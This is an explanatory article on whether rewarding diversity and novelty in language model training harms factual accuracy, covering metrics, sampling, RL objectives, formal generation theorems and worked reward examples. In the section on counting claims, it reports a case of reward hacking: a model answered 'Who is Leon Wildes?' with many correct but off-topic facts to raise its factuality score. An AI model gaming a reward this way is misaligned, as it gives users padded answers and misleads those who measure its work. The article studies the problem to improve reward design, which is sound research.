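# Rewarding Novelty and Diversity in Language Model Output and the Effect on Factual Accuracy

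## What novelty, diversity and factual accuracy mean, and how a reward trains a model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a distribution over possible continuations, so the same request can produce different answers. Developers can make the answers vary more by changing how the pieces are drawn, or by training the model with a reward for varied, original or less repetitive output. These methods are useful for brainstorming and fiction. But there are usually far more ways to be wrong about a fact than to be right, so encouraging unusual answers could also encourage false ones.

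Suppose someone asks a model eight times for a short biography of Marie Curie. The answers may state the same facts in different words. They may include different true facts, such as her birth in Warsaw, her Nobel Prizes of 1903 and 1911, or her mobile X-ray units in the First World War. Or they may disagree about a fact, with six correctly giving her birth year as 1867 and two giving it as 1876. Only the last case involves an error, but a program that just compares the texts will detect variation in all three.

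Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran into this problem while building a detector for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. When they resampled sentences of a biography, the new sentence often covered a different topic, such as profession instead of family, which doesn't indicate an error. So they broke each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, put those questions to the model several times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. On sentence-length answers to factual and arithmetic questions, variation in meaning identified wrong answers better than variation in wording did (0.79 against 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Disagreement about a single fact therefore suggests an error, but agreement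 is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it in all eight biographies.

### Four kinds of difference

Researchers use "novelty" and "diversity" for at least four quantities. *Diversity* is how much several outputs for the same prompt differ from one another. If each of the eight biographies makes ten true claims about a different part of Curie's life, diversity is high. *Novelty* is how much an output differs from a fixed reference, such as a source document, the training data or the published literature. If a model rewords an encyclopedia article and returns the same rewording eight times, the wording is novel but the outputs have no diversity.

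*Redundancy* is repetition of the same content within one output. Removing a second mention of the 1911 prize from every biography reduces redundancy but doesn't change how varied the set is. *Detail level* is the number of supported factual claims in a response. Adding the same ten true claims from the encyclopedia to all eight biographies raises it. Detail level differs from length because made-up claims also lengthen a response, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

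NoveltyBench, a widely used set of test prompts, measures diversity despite its name, because it compares samples with each other rather than with an outside reference.

Whether diversity is useful depends on the question. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts by what kind of difference between answers would be useful. No difference is useful for "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" allows for other correct countries and an encyclopedia question allows for other factual perspectives. They warn that a model with the wrong notion of diversity for encyclopedia questions could misrepresent historical events to avoid sameness. Answers can also be correct but lack diversity. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly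 asked models to prove that there are infinitely many primes and got Euclid's proof each time, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs. Unlike most measures of diversity, theirs counts only coverage of *valid* answers, so accuracy is part of the definition.

### Counting supported and unsupported claims

*Factual precision* is the share of a response's factual claims that evidence supports. If evidence supports eighteen of the twenty claims in a biography, its precision is 0.9. The other two are *unsupported claims*, which people often call hallucinations. *Faithfulness* is agreement with a source text that the model received, whether or not that text is true. If a newspaper article gets Curie's birth year wrong, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful but false. A summary that gives the correct year without noting the change is unfaithful, even though it is true.

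The usual way of counting goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. An annotator or a language model first splits the response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, so that "born in Warsaw" and "born in 1867" come apart. The checker then looks up each fact in a chosen knowledge source, which for their biographies was Wikipedia. The score of a response is

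precision = (atomic facts the source supports) / (all atomic facts in the response)

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it does not decline to answer. The method takes for granted that support is never debatable, that the source does not contradict itself and that every fact weighs the same. A wrong birth year costs as much as a wrong hobby.

Human annotators gave ChatGPT a score of 58%. This 2023 figure is out of date, but two patterns in the data are relevant to variety. Precision fell steeply for more obscure people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and was lower for facts that came late in a biography. A model pushed to write something different would presumably use up the well-known facts first, then move on to facts it gets wrong more often, though Min and colleagues did not test this. They also built an automatic checker whose best versions came within two percentage points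 of the human score for a whole model. It was less reliable on individual facts, which matters when the score is used to reward a single response.

Unlike biographies, most writing contains much that is not fact. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning single events or states with the detail needed to check them, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It searches Google for each claim and gives up to ten results to a language model, which labels the claim supported or unsupported. "Unsupported" is a much weaker verdict than "false". When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, nine claims (under 3%) contradicted, and the rest inconclusive. A model that moves from famous facts to obscure true ones may therefore lose measured precision only because the search finds no evidence for them.

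Precision has a bigger flaw as a target, which is that it favours short answers. Min and colleagues say plainly that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer. One correct fact earns a perfect score, and so do fifty, but as Chen and colleagues observe, one is far easier to produce. VeriScore's answer is to add a recall term. Let S be the number of supported claims and K the typical (median) number of claims for that kind of question:

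recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K = 20, a biography consisting of one true claim has precision 1 and recall 0.05, so its F1@K is about 0.10. A biography with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has precision 0.8 and recall 1, so its F1@K is about 0.89. The metric is still in use. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

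Counting the facts in a response does not measure whether they answer the question. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues saw a model respond to "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then reciting a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The response had high precision and many supported claims. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

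### What the diversity measures miss

The oldest diversity measures count words. A distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of sequences. Eight rewordings of one fact score as highly diverse, while changing a date from 1867 to 1876 barely affects the score. Longer texts also tend to score lower because they reuse more words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares such scores on news summaries, found that the model with the longest summaries looked least diverse, probably only because of their length, and concludes that scores at different lengths are not comparable. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) corrects for length by ranking each response only against others of the same length. Without a correction like this, a training method that only shortens answers can appear to make them more diverse.

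Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the score is the average distance between pairs. Texts on the same topic can score as similar even when their details differ. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) reports a model whose answers about the air speed of an unladen swallow ranged from 25 to 100 miles per hour, and notes that semantic similarity scores represent such differences badly. This is a serious weakness for anyone interested in accuracy. Rewording can also distort the score. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that lightly rewording correct solutions to mathematics problems was enough to put two solutions with the same method further apart than two with different methods, on both word-based and embedding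 distances.

A third approach counts answers that differ in substance. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. They labelled pairs of answers by that rule and trained a classifier on them, which matched human labels on 79% of held-out pairs. The score, distinct-k, is the number of groups left after equivalent answers among k samples are grouped together. Rewording an answer therefore adds little to the score, but a false answer can still form its own group. If nine of ten responses to "List a capital city in Africa" are Nairobi and the tenth is Lagos, which is not a capital, distinct-10 can rise from one to two because of the error. A second NoveltyBench score weights each new answer by a rating from a model of human preferences, but that model does not check answers against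 any source.

The measure closest to "choice of facts" comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They split many responses on a topic into claims, group claims that imply each other, and compute the share p of claims that falls in each group. Their score is

exp(−Σ p ln p)

which gives the effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims score 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, the score drops to about 2.6. An invented claim counts exactly like a true one, and Wright and colleagues list factuality among the matters their measure should be read alongside.

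Jain and colleagues compared several measures of diversity with human judgements of whether two responses differed meaningfully. Over 105 pairs, the correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary. On questions with a single correct answer, it fell to 0.43 and 0.25, though the exact figures deserve little weight because there were only fifteen such pairs. These questions matter for accuracy because if two answers really differ, at least one is wrong. A study that reports higher diversity on these measures without checking claims separately does not show how accuracy changed.

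### Sampling from the model

Before any training with rewards, the simplest way to vary output is to change the draw. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*. Suppose that at T = 1 a model continues "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw" at probability 0.80, "Poland" at 0.15 and "Paris" at 0.05. Raising T to 2 flattens these probabilities to about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.96, 0.03 and less than 0.01. The higher temperature raises the probability of both "Poland", which is true, and "Paris", which is false, because the formula uses only the model's scores and doesn't account for whether an answer is true.

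*Top-p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the least likely tokens instead. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it to suppress this "unreliable tail". The procedure keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p = 0.9 and the original figures, it keeps "Warsaw" and "Poland" and discards "Paris". It keeps more tokens when more continuations are plausible. However, it protects accuracy only when the errors are in the tail. If the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the procedure would have kept it.

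### Training with a reward

Training changes the distribution itself. A reward r(x, y) assigns a number to response y for prompt x. The part of it that rates how good the response is, the *quality score*, may come from a program that checks an answer against a known solution, from a judge model, or from a model of human preferences. The usual objective, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, set out before modifying it, is to maximise

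expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the difference. If the reference model spreads its probability equally over eight biographies and the trained model always returns the same one of them, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.08. With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts about 0.10 from the reward. The objective favors true responses only to the extent that the reward does or the reference model already did.

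Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, is a common way to pursue the objective. For each prompt the model produces a group of responses, and each response receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four biographies receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the tokens of the best biography more likely and those of the worst less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from a large shift in probability.

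Only the comparison within the group matters. Rewards of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0 give the same four advantages, so if the reward were factual precision, a biography with most of its claims unsupported would be reinforced as strongly as one with 90% supported. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 also give these advantages, even though the differences may be only noise in the checker. For this reason, Li and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues also use the plain difference from the mean.

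Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and needs no numerical reward during training. Its effect depends on whether the preferred responses were chosen for factual precision, diversity or general appeal.

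Ordinary reward training tends to narrow a model's output, because a second good answer gets no extra reward for being different. In extreme cases this becomes *mode collapse*, where outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a quality score alone, its average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08, and released models show a similar lack of variety. Researchers responded with the *diversity bonus*, a part of the reward that rises as a response differs more from the other samples for the same prompt. Some designs use a *gated bonus*, which goes only to responses that first pass a test of correctness or quality. A biography that wrongly says Curie was born in Paris differs from the other seven, but whether that raises its reward depends on how the formula combines the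 bonus with the quality score, and on whether the quality score reflects the mistake.

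## Formal results on covering many valid outputs without producing invalid ones

No reward formula could give both variety and accuracy if covering many valid answers always meant producing some invalid ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a mathematical version of this question. In its model, a language is any infinite set of strings, and a string is valid if it belongs to the set. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates that both sides know. It then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the generator outputs a string and is not told whether it is valid. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid and none has already appeared among the examples.

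The task therefore requires outputs that differ from the examples, and an output outside the language corresponds to a hallucination. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that a learner in this position usually can't work out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid new outputs is much easier. One algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

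### Why a cautious generator narrows its output

Numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose there are three candidates:

- A: all positive integers
- B: the numbers 1 to 100, plus all powers of ten
- C: the numbers 1 to 10, plus all powers of ten

C lies inside B, and B lies inside A. The adversary reveals 3, 7 and 1, which leaves all three possible. An output of 37 would be valid under A and B but not C, while 1,000 would be valid under all three. The generator can't assume A until an example rules it out, because if C is correct, every example will also belong to A. It would go on producing invalid numbers like 37 forever.

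With three candidates, the caution is temporary because, if the truth is A, the adversary must eventually reveal 101, which rules out B and C. But suppose the list has A and, for every n, a candidate containing only the numbers 1 to n and the powers of ten. However many examples have appeared, some candidate contains all of them and little else. A generator that outputs only new powers of ten never makes an error, whichever candidate is true, but if the truth is A, it covers at most seven of the first million valid numbers.

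The general algorithm has the same tendency. At each step, it takes the candidate languages that contain every example so far and keeps those contained in all the surviving candidates earlier in the list. These form a nested chain that eventually includes the true language permanently. The algorithm looks further down the list at every step and generates from the smallest language it has reached in the chain, so it eventually generates only from the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that it may generate from ever sparser parts of that language, which they compare to mode collapse. They left open whether every valid generator must lose breadth in this way.

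### Covering everything is usually impossible

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, gave a largely negative answer. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from the true language, and a generator is judged by the set of all strings it could output after training. A generator is *consistent* if the probability that this set contains any invalid or already seen string goes to zero as the number of examples grows. It has *breadth* if the probability that the set contains every unseen valid string goes to one.

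They prove that no generator in a very large class can have both properties when the list of candidates makes identification impossible. Such a generator's possible outputs would match the unseen part of the language exactly, so a learner could identify the true language by checking which strings the generator could produce. Gold and Angluin had shown that this is impossible for such lists. The longer list of powers of ten is one of them, because no finite set of examples separates A from the candidates with a large enough n.

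The proof requires a program that can decide whether the generator could output a given string. Such a program exists for any model that writes one token at a time. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, 2024) removes this condition for at least one list of candidates by showing that the impossibility holds there for every generator. Relaxing breadth so that a generator may miss any finite number of valid strings does not remove the impossibility for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

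If the learner also sees negative examples, meaning strings labelled as invalid, consistency with breadth becomes possible for every countable list. In the example, learning that 101 is invalid eliminates A and every candidate with n above 100. Kalavasis and colleagues take this result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It may also matter for the choice of rewards, though this is an inference, since a checker that marks false claims supplies negative examples and a bonus for being different does not.

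An earlier theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala puts a number on unavoidable error, but for a different requirement. They consider *calibrated* models, in which the strings that receive probability p make up a share p of the true distribution. As Kalavasis and colleagues summarise the result, under certain assumptions

error rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once in training) − (miscalibration) − 1/√n

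where n is the number of training examples. If 5% of facts appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least about 5% of its outputs are wrong when n is large. The bound weakens as calibration gets worse, so a model that avoids rare facts may escape it. The errors in this theorem come from matching the frequencies of the true distribution, which is a stricter demand than giving varied answers.

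### Covering a fixed share is always possible

Breadth as Kalavasis and colleagues define it is all or nothing. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, replaced it with a fraction. They put the valid strings in a fixed order, which could represent importance, and define

lower density = lim inf, as n → ∞, of (number of the first n valid strings that the generator outputs) / n

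The lim inf is the highest level that the fraction stays above in the long run, apart from dips below it that become arbitrarily small. Among the positive integers, the even numbers have a lower density of 1/2 and the powers of ten have a lower density of 0.

Kleinberg and Wei proved that for every countable list of languages, a generator can make only finitely many errors and still reach a lower density of at least 1/8. Later the same year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised the guarantee to 1/2. No generator can guarantee more, even when the list has only one language and the generator therefore knows which strings are valid, because the adversary can always reveal the first string that neither side has used and so claim half of them. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator that makes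 random choices can exceed this limit, reaching 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary has to fix its order in advance.

Cai and colleagues also have a simpler algorithm for the 1/2 guarantee, which illustrates more clearly how a generator can combine breadth with validity. It considers only the first part of the list, which it lengthens very slowly. At each step it outputs the smallest unused number in its current guess. In the powers-of-ten example, suppose it is considering A and the candidates up to n = 50. Once the adversary reveals 51, only A is left under consideration, and the generator can fill in small numbers freely until it adds more candidates. If the true candidate is n = 80, some of these outputs will be wrong, but only until that candidate comes under consideration. After that, the smallest surviving candidate is always contained in the true one.

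This considerably weakens the pessimistic reading of the impossibility theorem. A generator can't cover the whole language, but it can stay valid without limiting itself to a small part of it.

However, Kalavasis and colleagues consider what a generator could output at one moment, while density counts everything it outputs over an endless run in which examples keep arriving. Kleinberg and Wei show that for some lists of languages, a generator that names the language it is working from, and eventually names only languages inside the true one, must keep returning to languages with densities arbitrarily close to zero. Its outputs over the whole run can still be dense. Eight answers to one prompt are closer to the single moment than to the endless run, so the density theorems give less assurance about diversity than they may seem to.

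### Error rates, deadlines and gaps

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies generators that may keep making errors. It defines the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which the output is wrong. Countable collections never require a positive rate, so the results concern uncountable collections, whose members cannot be put in a numbered list. For any lower density from 0 to 1/2 and any positive hallucination rate, the paper constructs a collection for which these two values are the best possible.

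With a density of 0.3 and an error rate of 0.1, for example, some generator covers 30% of the language while making errors at 10% of steps. Giving up coverage would not bring the errors below 10%, and accepting errors at half of all steps would not raise the coverage above 30%. In these collections, each limit holds whatever the generator gives up on the other, so the hierarchy does not describe a trade-off between coverage and errors.

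Deadlines create a trade-off between covering valid outputs and avoiding invalid ones. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count the string in position i towards timely density only if the generator outputs it by time D(i). They prove that for some lists, any generator that eventually stops making errors has a timely density of zero, however late the deadlines are.

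The powers-of-ten list shows why. The adversary reveals the numbers 1 to 100 and then only powers of ten for a very long time. If the truth is the candidate with n = 100, a generator that eventually stops making errors must at some point output only numbers from that candidate. Meanwhile, the deadlines for 101, 102 and thousands of other numbers pass. The adversary then reveals 101 and repeats the process with a larger n.

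The generator can fix this by continuing to guess outside the safe set, but less and less often. With an error rate that shrinks towards zero, it can reach the full 1/2 for any deadline D(i) that grows faster than linearly in i. The theorem also shows that if D(i) = i², the error rate can't shrink faster than about 1/√t, which is on the order of one in a thousand by the millionth output. Longer deadlines require fewer errors. This is the closest that this line of theory comes to proving that variety reduces accuracy, though the share of outputs that must be errors shrinks towards zero.

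Another weakness of density is that it averages over the whole order. If a block of about k numbers starting at 2ᵏ is removed from the positive integers for every k, the remaining set still has lower density 1, although its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore use a stricter measure, lower Banach density, which is taken over every long stretch of the order instead of only those that start at the beginning. If nearby positions represent related strings, as they do in an embedding, a long gap is a topic that the generator almost never covers. They prove that for some countable lists, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

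How bad this gets depends on how the candidates nest. In the powers-of-ten example, only A is a limit of ever larger candidates, and the guarantee of 1/2 returns whenever the number of such levels is finite. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei work out the best local coverage for each possible true language, which can be any value from 0 to 1/2. When the strings are represented on a single line, one generator achieves the best value for every language. In two or more dimensions, achieving the best value for one language can mean doing worse on another, so a designer has to choose which to favour. The unmodified measure can also be zero in higher dimensions even when the true language is known and errors are easy to avoid, because long, thin boxes can single out strings that the generator missed.

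### The argument that creativity requires hallucination

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that creativity and factuality are fundamentally at odds in real models. Part of their case is that higher temperatures make text both more varied and more often wrong, which is a question for decoding experiments to settle. The rest is a general argument with two premises.

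One premise is that accuracy and creativity share a fixed budget:

accuracy + α × creativity = κ

Here κ is the model's total capacity and α is the weight on creativity. The equation implies that any gain in creativity lowers accuracy, but Mohsin and colleagues posit it and don't derive it, so the trade-off is an assumption. Even if there were a ceiling, a model could be below it. For example, if α = 1 and the ceiling is 1.2, a model with an accuracy of 0.6 and a creativity of 0.3 could improve on both. Mohsin and colleagues also say that α reflects what a task requires, and is low for medical advice and high for fiction. Such a weight describes what a user wants, so it can't determine how much accuracy a model loses when its output becomes more varied.

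Their other premise, about novelty, is that a model that generated only what its training data supports would produce no hallucinations and nothing new. To improvise, a model must produce text that had almost no probability in the training data, and such text is a hallucination when it introduces factual errors. The conclusion follows only if unseen or improbable text must include errors, so the argument needs support for that claim.

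Mohsin and colleagues themselves report that 2–3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably wrong, so a model that only repeated its training data would repeat those errors. A model can also produce true text that it has never seen. For example, the sum of two random twelve-digit numbers has probably never appeared in print, but a model that adds correctly will state it correctly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows this more generally, because an output counts as a success in their game only if it is both unseen and valid.

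Low probability is no better as a sign of falsehood. If a model gives each word of a true twenty-word sentence a probability of one half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million. The model may give a popular misconception a far higher probability. It matters whether the probability is low because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because there are many good ways to continue. Mohsin and colleagues draw this distinction and accept that variety does not reduce correctness in the second case. Their claim that models have no explicit way to tell the two cases apart is too strong, because the semantic entropy measure of Farquhar and colleagues partly does so by checking whether repeated answers to one factual question differ in meaning.

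Their proofs that hallucination is inevitable don't link it to creativity. The main proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question i as something other than model i's answer. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, even a model that always gives the same answer.

More narrowly, a method that makes all unlikely continuations more likely, without information about which are true, will still produce more errors where the model knows little. The size of that increase can only be determined by measurement.

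### What the theorems leave out

Membership in a formal language is a crude stand-in for factual accuracy. A string is either in the language or not, so a biography with eighteen supported claims out of twenty is invalid. Two rewordings of the same fact are different strings, so a generator can raise its density by paraphrasing. The model also assumes that every training example is valid. Kalavasis and colleagues explicitly exclude errors learned from bad training data, such as "The Earth is flat", from their definition of hallucination, but a fact-checker would count them as errors.

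Most of the guarantees hold only in the limit. When errors stop depends on the true language and the order of the examples, and the generator can't detect that it has reached that point. With random examples, Kalavasis and colleagues show that the probability that the generator is inconsistent can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so the theorem doesn't give an error rate for any particular training run.

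The proofs also do not include a reward. Their generators follow rules designed to keep outputs valid, whereas a language model is trained to maximise its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A bonus that rewards false answers can therefore make a model less accurate, even on a task where some generator can cover many valid outputs without producing invalid ones.

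## What different reward formulas pay for a false but unusual answer

Suppose someone asks a model eight times to name an element that Marie Curie discovered. The model answers radium five times, polonium twice and uranium once. Radium and polonium are correct, but uranium, the most unusual answer, is false because Martin Klaproth discovered it in 1789. Whether training makes the uranium answer more or less common depends on how the reward formula combines correctness with difference.

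The calculations below use these counts as the model's starting probabilities: 62.5% for radium, 25% for polonium and 12.5% for uranium. Advantages are plain differences from the group mean.

### Why rewarding correctness alone narrows output

If each true answer gets a reward of 1 and the false one gets 0, the group mean is 7/8. Each true answer then has an advantage of +1/8, and uranium has −7/8. Radium and polonium have the same advantage per sample, but the update reinforces radium more because it has five samples and polonium has two.

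When the objective includes a KL penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

optimal probability of y = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the starting probability of each true answer by e², or about 7.4, and leaves uranium's unchanged. After rescaling, radium has 70%, polonium 28% and uranium 2%.

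Radium has gained 7.6 percentage points and polonium only 3.0. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that a correct answer's gain is always proportional to its starting probability, which they call reinforcement bias. They also prove that limited sampling creates a selection bias. An answer with probability p appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight samples, that probability is 90% for polonium but only 8% for a true answer that starts at 1%. In their model, a true answer that is never sampled gets no reward, so it loses probability just as a false one does.

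Radium is 2.5 times as likely as polonium both before and after training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the ratio between any two answers with equal rewards stays the same whatever the value of β, so weakening the penalty never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the other. But with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times more likely than one that was equally likely before training. A preference model could easily produce a gap of that size by chance.

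They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. By the end of training, all but one of the ordinary runs produced only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model favoured, but at least one settled on 2. The formula can't account for a run settling on 2, so the training process must narrow the output more than the formula's optimum requires.

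Researchers disagree about how well the KL penalty protects against mode collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximising reward without the penalty inevitably collapses the distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the penalty only opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero. Both readings of the formula are correct, but the guarantee has little practical value when β is small, because a probability above zero can still be as low as 10⁻⁴³.

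### Treating true and false answers differently

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which subtracts γ × ln π_ref(y) from the reward. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the reward most for rare answers. At the optimum, this raises each starting probability to the power 1 − γ/β, which brings the probabilities of radium and polonium closer together but also makes the false answer, uranium, more likely.

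Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, gives the bonus only to correct answers. For incorrect answers it reverses the bonus's sign by adding γ × ln π_ref(y), which lowers the reward. The table shows the optimal policies for the Curie question with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25.

| Reward | Radium | Polonium | Uranium (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Correctness only | 70.1% | 28.0% | 1.9% |
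| Entropy bonus for all answers | 59.1% | 37.4% | 3.6% |
| Entropy bonus for true answers only | 60.5% | 38.2% | 1.3% |
| Differential smoothing | 61.0% | 38.6% | 0.5% |

The bonus for all answers nearly doubles the share of false answers compared with rewarding correctness alone. Restricting the bonus to true answers gives the same ratio of radium to polonium without that increase. Differential smoothing also penalises a rare error more than a common one.

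The paper's main theorem compares the two kinds of bonus under the same limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. For any policy trained with the general bonus, some policy trained with the differential bonus is at least as correct. The paper states that this policy is also at least as diverse, but the printed inequality for diversity points the wrong way under the paper's own definition. The theorem assumes that the reward scores every response correctly, which is much more likely to hold in arithmetic than in biography.

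The tests used mathematics problems and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Gai and colleagues report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. On Countdown, differential smoothing beat ordinary GRPO by about 4% at every k. On five mathematics benchmarks, it gained 0.2–2.9% at k = 1 and 0.5–6.7% at k = 64. In one comparison, ordinary GRPO fell behind the original model at 3,072 attempts, while differential smoothing was still ahead of it at 8,192.

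The effect of an entropy bonus given to all answers, correct or not, depended on how many correct solutions a problem had. Pass@8 rose by 3.4% on Countdown, where problems averaged 15.7 solutions, but fell by 6% on mathematics problems averaging 3.7 solutions and by 9% on logic puzzles averaging 1.5. Many factual questions have only one right answer, so such a bonus would presumably do the most harm on those, but none of these tests involved factual claims.

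### Adding, multiplying and gating the bonus

The entropy bonus measures how unlikely an answer is for the model. A diversity bonus compares the answer with the rest of its group instead. Let d be the share of the other seven samples that give a different answer. Then d is 3/7 for radium, 6/7 for polonium and 1 for uranium. There are three common ways to combine d with correctness:

- added: correctness + λd
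- multiplied: correctness × d
- gated: correctness + λd for a correct answer, and no bonus for an incorrect one

The weight λ sets the size of the bonus. The formulas give these rewards:

| Answer | d | Added, λ = 1 | Added, λ = 3 | Multiplied | Gated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium (five samples) | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.29 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Polonium (two samples) | 0.86 | 1.86 | 3.57 | 0.86 | 1.86 |
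| Uranium (one sample, false) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group mean | 0.61 | 1.48 | 2.70 | 0.48 | 1.36 |

With the added bonus, uranium earns λ and radium earns 1 + 3λ/7, so uranium outscores radium once λ exceeds 1.75. Uranium's advantage stays negative until λ reaches about 2.23, because the two polonium answers raise the mean. Above that value, training makes the false answer more common. Radium's advantage turns negative much earlier, once λ exceeds 0.7. At λ = 3, training therefore makes uranium more common and radium, the most common true answer, less common.

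The multiplied bonus gives uranium nothing, but in this group it has exactly the same effect as adding the bonus with λ = 1. Every reward in the added column is 1 higher than in the multiplied column, and subtracting the group mean removes this difference. The risk in adding the bonus therefore comes from the choice of the weight λ.

Experiments are consistent with this. Li and colleagues' DARLING method multiplies the two parts of the reward, but they got similar results when they put the parts on the same scale and added them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested added bonuses with weights of 1, 10 and 100. A weight of 1 increased diversity only modestly, while 10 and 100 increased it a lot but lowered accuracy on general benchmarks when the model was producing varied answers.

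A gated bonus, which only correct answers receive, is much less sensitive to the bonus weight λ. The answer "uranium" gets a reward of 0 at any λ, and raising λ only puts it further below the mean reward. DIVER, a method for tasks with checkable answers, uses a gate.

A subtler problem with the product is that a false answer can raise the rewards of the true answers in the same group. If the model had answered radium a sixth time instead of uranium, the group's multiplied rewards would have totalled 3.43 instead of 3.86, because each radium answer would have had fewer answers to differ from. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* when they mapped the average score of every possible policy over two correct answers and one incorrect one. Under the product, a model that was wrong half the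 time scored higher than one that almost always gave the same correct answer.

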